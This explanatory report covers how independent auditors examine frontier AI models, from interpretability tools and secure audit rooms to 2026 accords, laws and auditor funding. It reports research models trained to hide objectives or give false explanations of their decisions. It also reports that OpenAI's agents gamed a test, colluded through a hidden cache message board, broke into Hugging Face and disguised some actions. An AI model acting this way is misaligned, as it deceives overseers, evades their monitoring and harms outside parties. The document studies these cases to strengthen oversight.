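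An auditor can't treat a good reconstruction score as proof that a tool's descriptions are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment with a small Qwen model in which researchers deliberately started the tool off with implausible descriptions, something nobody would do when building a real auditing tool. After training, its score was nearly as good as a normal tool's, yet 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. The second copy of the model, which does the reconstruction, had apparently learned to decode nonsense.

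The tool can still provide evidence that a black-box auditor could not get. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the tool's descriptions showed signs in 16 percent of cases that Claude suspected it was being tested, although Claude never said so. The figure was 26 percent on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1 percent in ordinary conversations with users.

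Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them indirectly. When they made test questions more realistic, the tool detected suspicion of being tested less often or equally often, as one would expect. They consider the figures useful for comparing tests, but not for measuring how often the model thinks it is being tested. In one blackmail scenario, the tool detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer.

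### AuditBench: comparing tools on 56 models

One planted objective is a small sample, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained four models for each behaviour, two on documents describing it and two on sample conversations. Within each pair, one model had stronger training against confessing.

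An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Needs activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
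| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use activations. The helper model made a big difference because agents working alone often ignored a good tool. In two thirds of the runs where raw text completion was available, they never tried it.

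Steering means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activations to push the model in some direction. Steering towards honesty hurt the agents' results because the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time on them. On average, the five tools that used activations, including honesty steering, still helped with the easier models. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, agents with one of these tools succeeded 46.9 percent of the time, compared with 40.2 percent for agents with only ordinary chat. On models with the stronger training, the five tools lowered the average success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

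In a few cases, inspecting the model's internals made a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. In the easier version of this model, the auditing agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with a tool that answers questions about activations. But with two of the black-box tools with helpers, it did so in 15.

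Getting these results requires more than a customer's chat window. Raw text completion and having the model write the user's messages both depend on control over the formatting that a company normally puts around a conversation. The developer would have to grant that control, which makes this an API audit. AuditBench therefore suggests that auditors should ask for this inexpensive access first, and that weights are less urgent for such behaviours.

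The hardest models to audit were those that had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these, the average success rate was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. If a future model hides its behaviour equally well, neither kind of access may help much with present tools. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their versions a future model would resemble. A more capable agent, or a human expert, might learn more from the activations than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

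### Models that give false explanations

A tool may appear to read a model's internals when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate what a tool gets from the internals from what the model's own explanations reveal. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, such as whether to violate a safety policy given the level of oversight and the time since the last request. Each model followed a hidden rule that used only one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their rule honestly, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a false one based on entirely different facts.

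An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the model explained itself honestly, asking it for a reason worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When it gave no explanation or a false one, the best tools raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools estimate how much the decision would change if each fact changed slightly, which is the closest equivalent to tracing an input through source code. Sparse autoencoders and two other popular methods gave no reliable benefit. They mostly detected which facts were in the question, whether or not the model used them.

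Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. For an ideal predictor,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

where *I* is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the transcript, the explanation and the new case. (The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) If the model has already given its full rule honestly, *I* is zero and the tool cannot help. Weight-level access is therefore most valuable when a model's own account is missing or false, which is also when an auditor most needs help. So far the measured benefit is small even then, and these were simple rules in models with only 2 billion weights.

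The benefit of tools that use activations also depends on the behaviour being audited. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical models with planted biases. Three such tools helped an auditing agent find racial bias, but one of them, steering, lowered the recovery rate for age bias by 0.21. Black-box auditing tended to work better on models that put their bias into words more often (correlation 0.79).

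### Behaviour that nobody planted

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what an audit should find, but planted behaviours may differ from the faults that arise in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviours vary with the training method and may not carry over to natural ones. The researchers therefore studied how existing models behave. They showed an AI agent a transcript and a claim that a certain change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, then asked the agent to judge whether the claim was true. They could check its answer by making the change.

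Some agents also had a tool that reads activations, but according to Anthropic, none of them did better than an agent that saw only the transcript. This result is probably more relevant to real audits than a game with an invented Oxford paper, although it concerns predictions about one prompt at a time. It does not test whether the tools could reveal an objective a model is hiding.

A simpler exercise tested whether an audit can recognise obvious sabotage without wrongly flagging normal models. In January 2026, Anthropic gave a human auditor and an AI agent five models to examine. Three had learned to delete data or break code when Anthropic's own staff used them, but had not been trained to hide it. The auditor identified all three and flagged neither of the normal models. Failure would have been alarming, but success is only weak evidence that an audit would catch a model that conceals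 its sabotage. Including normal models was a good idea, because an auditor who is told that every model has a secret will probably report one even where none exists.

### What interpretability researchers expect

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts work together. If that had succeeded, reading a model might have become much like reading source code. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why the team has changed direction. A complete explanation has proved difficult, while turning activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's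 team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Lindsey also gives a reason auditors will need these tools more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, an API audit that relies on the raw chain of thought will reveal less with each model generation.

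Some researchers still think a fuller explanation is possible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that a single neuron (one of a network's small units) does many unrelated jobs. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model made sense, but 99 to 100 percent of them became easy to interpret after ordinary design improvements, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights.

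Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it's correct, an auditor who understood each neuron separately would still not know what the neurons do together. Many of the worst flaws in voting systems were in the connections between components, and reviewers missed some of those flaws even though they could read every line of code.

### Why leaked weights are worse than leaked code

The leak of Diebold's source code embarrassed the company and may have helped attackers, but it also let outside researchers warn the public. Nobody could run an election with the code alone, and Diebold could in principle correct the flaws. Someone who steals a model's weights has the product itself, and can run it without paying, leave out the safety classifiers and train away its refusals. The developer could not monitor the stolen copy for misuse, suspend the user's account or withdraw the model.

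Stealing a model's weights can be physically easy. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Frontier models are larger but can still be copied. Goyal and colleagues add that companies worry about trade secrets and personal data. Even API access can help outsiders extract training data or train a cheaper imitation, and an auditor with the weights could do more.

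These risks do not arise with open-weight models, which has affected which models researchers study. AuditBench used Meta's Llama, and *Pando* used a small Google model. The evidence on Claude's internals comes from Anthropic's own staff. Researchers have therefore done little to test how much an independent auditor could learn from the weights of a closed frontier model.

### Secure rooms and what they prevent

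A developer can let auditors study a model without giving them a copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. Auditors can also send their analysis programs to a protected computer at the company and receive only the results.

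Limiting how much data can leave the room is a simple protection against theft. If the limit were 1 gigabyte a day, smuggling out the 140 gigabytes in the example would take 140 days. But the limit would also force honest auditors to do nearly all their analysis inside. A Llama model of that size has 80 layers and produces 8,192 numbers, called activations, per layer for each token. That is about 1.3 megabytes per token, so the activations for one conversation of 1,000 tokens would exceed the daily limit.

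It therefore matters which tools auditors can bring in and run on the company's computers. The natural language autoencoder needs two trainable copies of the model and a lot of computing power, and it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads. An auditor who can only view activations on the company's computer can't build one. If the company supplies its own version, the auditor has to rely on a tool from the company being audited.

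A secure room also makes findings harder to confirm. In the Ohio review, a colleague could follow a written description and repeat an attack on another machine. To repeat a test on a closed model, a second auditor would need access to the same version of the weights, possibly months later. The company may also be able to see every program the first auditor ran, and could train its next model to pass those tests.

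Working on site does not guarantee reviewers enough time or freedom. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and their scope was limited to seven questions agreed in advance. Ohio's university teams had about nine weeks and still ran out of time.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits, but consider the top two not yet feasible for technical and organisational reasons. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. For now, a company could make a secure room more useful by letting auditors install and test their tools before the audit starts. It could also keep a sealed copy of the weights and the auditors' programs so that a different team can repeat the work later.

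## Who chooses and pays AI auditors, and what standard they apply

The laboratories that tested voting systems had the source code and still passed flawed systems. Vendors chose and paid the laboratories, which applied a narrow standard and had little oversight. Even an AI auditor who could inspect every weight of a model might fail for the same reasons. As of December 2026, most of the rules that could prevent this are voluntary, not yet in effect or only proposed.

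### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them.

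Each company promised four layers of control. First, the company monitors its models during training and use for risks such as dangerous abilities in cybersecurity or biology. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same thing. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the wording of these promises.

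Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duty, though the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

The accord had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Stan's list, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company that signs a contract on 31 December and gets its first report two years later will have kept its promise.

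The order of the dates is also a little odd, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that their controls must meet. If an auditor helps write those standards, it will later check its own advice.

### What is law and what is only proposed

Several American states have passed laws of their own. Many of the state laws and bills call an approved auditor an "independent verification organization", or IVO. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys these laws and bills. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the laws of Illinois, California and Virginia in more detail. The coalition advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California measures, so it is not neutral about them.

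| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it provides for |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026, audits from 2028 | Yearly outside audits of large frontier developers |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026, approvals due by 2028 | State approval of auditors, but no duty to hire one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in 2026, registration due by 2029 | A public register that AI auditors must join |
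| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | A trial with up to five approved auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in April 2026 | A study of whether to license auditors |
| Ohio HB 628 | Proposed | A voluntary licence for auditors |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Discussion draft | Auditors licensed mainly by a federal centre for AI standards |
| FRONTIER AI Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed in July 2026 | Assessments of large frontier developers every six months |

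Illinois's law is the only American one in the table that requires a developer to have an audit, and only from 2028. It also has rules on what auditors may see and on keeping and publishing the results. California will have a list of approved auditors but won't require anyone to use them.

The FRONTIER AI Act, which Congress has not passed, would go furthest by having auditors licensed through the Department of Commerce check twice a year that developers were reducing catastrophic risks. OpenAI is among its supporters, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

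The European Union has more law in force. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. The act does not require an outside evaluator, but companies can sign a code of practice as one way of showing that they comply, and signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The two main exceptions are when a model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, and when the company searched early for a qualified evaluator but could not find one. The second exception is understandable while there are few evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to want more of them.

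The European Commission can also examine a model itself if the company's documents don't settle whether it has complied, or to investigate a serious risk, particularly after a warning from the Commission's panel of scientists. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code alone would reveal much less about a model than its weights would, so a lot depends on whether the Commission reads "technical means and tools" to include the weights. Under the act as adopted, these powers began on 2 August 2026. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

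This resembles California in 2007, where vendors hired laboratories for routine approval but the Secretary of State could order a separate review. She did, and the review found flaws that would not otherwise have come to light.

### Controls that work "as intended"

Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides what these are intended to do. Suppose it designs a classifier to block 90 percent of requests for help with a dangerous procedure. An auditor who finds that it does can truthfully report that the control works as intended, even though one request in ten still gets through.

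The companies have already published safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle dangerous abilities. An auditor could measure a company against its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18 percent, and a framework that combined the best practice of every company would have scored 54 percent. Several companies have since published fuller versions, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear authority to make decisions.

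Companies also have a large part in writing future standards. The signatories of the accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) contains recommendations that the company hopes will inform emerging standards. OpenAI knows a lot about testing its models, and standards should draw on that knowledge. But voting machine vendors at least had to meet a standard that the federal government issued.

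### Would a detailed standard help?

The best argument for a detailed standard is that without one, nobody can tell a thorough audit from an empty one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could fulfil the accord with assessments of vastly different rigour. The accord does not define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers from stricter qualifications, but anyone can check these omissions in the text of the accord.

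A clear rule also gives an auditor something to cite when a client objects. The ban on interpreted code in voting machines was such a rule. The laboratories ignored it, but outsiders could later prove that they had, which would have been impossible if the rule had only required "appropriate" software.

The argument against a standard is that auditors may test only what it lists. Voting laboratories did this for years, and a standard for AI would go out of date much faster. A list of tests written for the chatbots of 2023 would have missed most of what agents can do now. A standard could also make a poor test compulsory, because the science is unsettled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what the assessor wants to know, and that experts disagree about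 which risks matter most.

Brundage and colleagues worry about both problems. They want a standard process, but they would let auditors choose the methods, define their own measures and widen the scope if something unexpected turns up. Kalkar and colleagues would give auditors less freedom. Lawmakers would decide which risks need an independent check, and auditors would verify whether a system meets specified requirements. They fear that auditors with more freedom could bring in their own political or ideological priorities.

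They also disagree about what to audit. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on the companies that build the most capable models. Kalkar and colleagues think the use matters more than the model. The same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an outside check. Some of Kalkar's colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI in such settings and would benefit if audits covered uses as well as models. Their example is still a good one, because an audit of the model alone would not show an employer whether its hiring system was fair.

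A workable compromise would be to set detailed rules for the audit but leave most of the tests open. The rules could specify the minimum access, the time, the conflicts that disqualify an auditor, and what a report must contain. Kalkar and colleagues suggest recording with each finding the version examined, the permitted uses, the connected tools and everything the auditor left out. Such a record would have made the limits of Florida's firmware review harder to overlook. The auditor would still need some time to attack the system in whatever way looks promising, without following a list. The federal voting programme now similarly combines fixed requirements with penetration tests.

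### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report also need to know how hard the auditors looked. The four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, called AI Assurance Levels or AALs, are meant to tell them:

| Level | What the auditors do | What a reader can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on what the company provides, and mainly examine a particular system | The system had certain properties, if the company's information was right | Yes, the best of current practice |
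| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | The findings also cover how the company manages risk | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted across the company's systems and procedures | The findings depend on few untested assumptions | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Check enough to rule out significant deception by the company | The findings hold even if the company tried to mislead the auditors | Not yet |

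Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At that level, an auditor who receives a model through the company's interface mostly has to trust that it is the right model. That may be enough for a careless but honest company, but no level currently available would be enough for one with something to hide.

The levels describe how much confidence an audit supports, not how safe a model is. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible. If companies advertised the number by itself, customers could easily mistake it for a grade, as counties did with "Qualified" voting systems.

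The accord does not mention any such level, so each company can decide how deep its audit goes. The FRONTIER AI Act or a later standard could set a minimum and raise it as methods improve. The people who designed the levels would gain from a rule that required more auditing. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing, and some of the 45 or so other contributors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems. But they also say that half the levels on their scale are unachievable for now, which would be surprising if they only wanted to sell audits.

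### Who may audit, and who chooses

According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers now largely decide who tests their models and who pays for the tests. They also report that Anthropic worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a new evaluation practice. An evaluator that a developer helped set up may do excellent work, but it will have trouble convincing outsiders that it is independent.

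Who chooses the auditor can matter even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five firms are available, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of rejecting a certain weak safeguard. An auditor drawn by lot would pass the safeguard 20 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of the five would pass it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. A company that can identify such a firm from early conversations or the firm's previous reports can hire it.

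For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people to wait before moving from an AI company to an audit firm or the reverse.

A second problem is that few auditors have a record that anyone could check. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the field's science and independence. California's law addresses part of this by requiring an approved auditor to show expertise, independence and documented methods. A laboratory with records like Ciber's should fail the documentation requirement. SysTest's suspension showed that auditors also need continued inspection after approval.

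Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created that board in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

Registration could also do some harm. According to the Transparency Coalition, California's AB 1405 prohibits any unregistered person or company from offering or conducting an AI audit. Registration is sensible for firms that sell their opinion to a developer, but the people who found the worst flaws in voting systems were mostly academics without accreditation, and some worked without the vendor's permission. If officials interpreted "AI audit" broadly, a researcher who tested a chatbot and published the results might have to register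 first.

### Company fees and the alternatives

There are good arguments for letting the companies pay. They profit from the models, so it seems fair that they pay to have them checked. They can start an audit quickly and share secrets under an ordinary contract. With private auditors, the public would also not have to rely entirely on governments, which may lack the skills or react too slowly, as Brundage and colleagues point out. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessments can add independence and expertise, though it repeatedly limits this to cases "where appropriate". The forum is an association of the leading developers, and its members would normally decide what is appropriate.

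The Transparency Coalition relies on reputation to keep such auditors honest. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed when the fraud came out. But the risk of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving the books, and investors had already lost their money by the time the firm collapsed. Reputation also keeps auditors honest only if their failures become known, and outsiders could not see Ciber's reports.

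The companies could instead pay the auditor but have someone else choose it, as the EAC's chair wanted for voting laboratories. The auditor would still depend on the companies' fees, but no company could reward it for a lenient report. This is the smallest change that would deal with the problem of the five auditors, and the companies would pay no more than they do now. But the next auditor on the list may know nothing about the system it has to audit.

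A pooled fund would separate the two further. Developers would pay into it, and an intermediary would select qualified auditors and pay them. Kalkar and colleagues want auditors to be financially independent of the companies they examine without burdening taxpayers, and discuss how such a fund could collect and distribute money. It matters whether payments are compulsory, because a company that dislikes a report could otherwise threaten to leave, and with only a handful of large developers, losing one would hurt the fund. The intermediary also needs protection from the companies and from politicians, or they will pressure it instead of the auditors.

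Rubio-Licht describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea goes back to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers, who pay for it through fees. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI body without mandatory membership and federal supervision would be much weaker than FINRA.

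Governments can also test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests the institute has carried out since November 2023. The institute doesn't need developers' fees, so a developer can't punish it by hiring someone else. But it still needs access to the models, and a company can give it very little time with them.

Public funding does not guarantee openness either. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models. The administration had based the framework on an executive order of 2 June and had not released it by 9 September. A confidential government review may protect the country from a dangerous model, but voters and customers learn little from it.

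None of these options is clearly best for every audit. Company fees would probably be enough for a routine check against clear rules, if someone other than the company assigns the auditor and inspects its work. The case for public or pooled money is much stronger when the audit examines whether a company has misled the public.

### What companies did with outside findings

An independent auditor with a good standard achieves little if the company can ignore the results. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to measure how often companies do this. They collected 449 reports on frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings.

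Casper and colleagues then looked for findings that a company should have responded to. They kept 211 unfavourable, evidence-based findings about identifiable models or developers, each describing a possible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each one, the researchers searched for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding.

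They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86 percent. They could trace an effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

Companies may have corrected some flaws quietly, either to avoid attracting attackers or because they had already found the flaws themselves and saw no reason to credit anyone, so the 86 percent does not measure how often they ignored a problem. If they had silently dealt with half of the 154, they would have responded to 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 percent. Casper also contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues, which argues for more auditing, and the strict definition of a response makes the companies look worse. But there is a good reason for that definition, because if a company does not say what it changed, no outsider can check whether the change worked, and the evaluator cannot tell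 whether to test again.

The company had no formal duty to consider what most of these evaluators found. The auditors hired under the accord should be harder to ignore, since they will report to a board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed. That is an improvement on voting certification in 2007, when no one was responsible for following up on flaws in approved systems. But the committee is part of the company, and the accord sets no penalty if it does nothing.

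The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking fixes. A simple version would require the company to answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date and let the auditor repeat the test afterwards. Public test reports on voting systems already provide part of this.

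## What AI auditors are shown and what they may publish

California and Ohio commissioned their own reviews of voting systems in 2007, so their officials could publish findings that the vendors disliked. Auditors usually see an AI company's confidential material at the company's invitation, and the company can remove confidential information from their report. The audited company therefore helps write the terms that govern what the public learns.

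### Public reports and confidential appendices

California published much more than the findings of its review. The California Secretary of State's archive includes the state's contract with the University of California, the reviewers' names and qualifications, and the security plans for the tests. The state released draft criteria for comment on 22 March 2007, ten weeks before the reviewers started, and six vendors and 17 counties were among those who responded. Vendors could object to the terms before the work began, and anyone can now compare what the state asked for with what it received.

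The reviewers could not publish everything they found. A description precise enough for a colleague to repeat an attack would also help an attacker, and counties were about to use the same machines again. The reviewers therefore described many flaws only in general terms in the public reports and put the details in confidential appendices. David Wagner, one of the university's principal investigators, wrote a statement on protecting security-sensitive information, which the state published with the source code reports.

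Readers of the public reports still learned what could go wrong and who could cause it. For example, they learned that the keys protecting California's elections could be extracted from a Sequoia machine from another state, but not how to do it. One drawback of the appendices was that they reached the Ohio team too late to save it much work. But a confidential appendix keeps the evidence available to readers outside the company, which a deletion does not.

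The table compares California's review of Sequoia's code with two AI investigations from 2026:

| | Sequoia's code | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | The state | None, but OpenAI asked for the investigation | None, by agreement with Anthropic |
| People and time | Eight people, about six weeks | Three people, six days on site | About 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks |
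| Scope | More than 800,000 lines of code | Seven agreed questions | How far AI has sped up the company's research |
| Main evidence | Source code and documents | Agents' messages and transcripts | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Payment | State contract with the university | No fee, about $400,000 in API credits | No fee, free use of models |
| Sensitive details | In a confidential appendix | OpenAI could remove them | Anthropic could remove them |

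### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software packages from the same internal system, and some discovered that they could leave messages in its cache. About 1,200 agents used the cache as a message board. They soon worked out how to generate the data they were supposed to retrieve, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

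This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. OpenAI gave the three researchers more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chain of thought. This was unusually good access to the records of a serious failure, and Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI for providing it before finishing its own investigation.

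The agreed questions covered what the agents did, how they cooperated and why they joined the attack. They left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's planned remedies. The investigators could therefore describe how the agents reasoned during the attack, but could not determine whether training had encouraged such behaviour or whether OpenAI's remedies would prevent it.

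OpenAI published its own account on the same day. According to Fortune (2026), it was 37 pages long and covered events before and after the attack, while the 91-page outside report covered a much shorter period. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims. The public has only OpenAI's account of most of what happened outside those few days in July.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they raised questions about how the company had assembled the data, it invited them back twice and gave them a more complete set of transcripts. They corrected at least one misunderstanding during the extra visits. They had thought that "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was a stage of a project, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name.

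Six days was still very little time for so much material. At 30 seconds each, 70,000 messages and files would take 583 hours to read, or more than eight days of nonstop reading for each of three people. The investigators therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The Ohio reviewers had shown that an attacker could alter a voting machine's logs. In this case, the agents under investigation had themselves disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, so the investigators also had to allow for false records.

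Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model involved, an unreleased internal OpenAI model. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would behave the same way under other conditions.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

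In a footnote, the investigators say they knew that a difficult experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers could not have seen this pressure from the text alone. California's reviewers had less reason to worry about discouraging future reviews, because a vendor that refused one risked losing its approval to sell in the state.

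OpenAI had little legal obligation to explain the breach to the public. Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach, in which agents broke into a real company during a test, did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53. The law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

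METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

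METR spent about 27 person-weeks studying how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research, compared with less than four on site for the Hugging Face investigation. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

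Readers can judge the public part of the evidence for themselves, but not the evidence that METR found most useful. METR estimated from a combined benchmark score that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the benchmarks understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

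Anthropic removed most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by explaining that the company could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether a finding depended significantly on them. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

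Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because faster progress elsewhere could increase the risks that METR was studying. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the loss greater. METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both quite uncertain about what it meant, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. A reliable summary would have been almost as useful as the evidence if all of it had supported the same conclusion.

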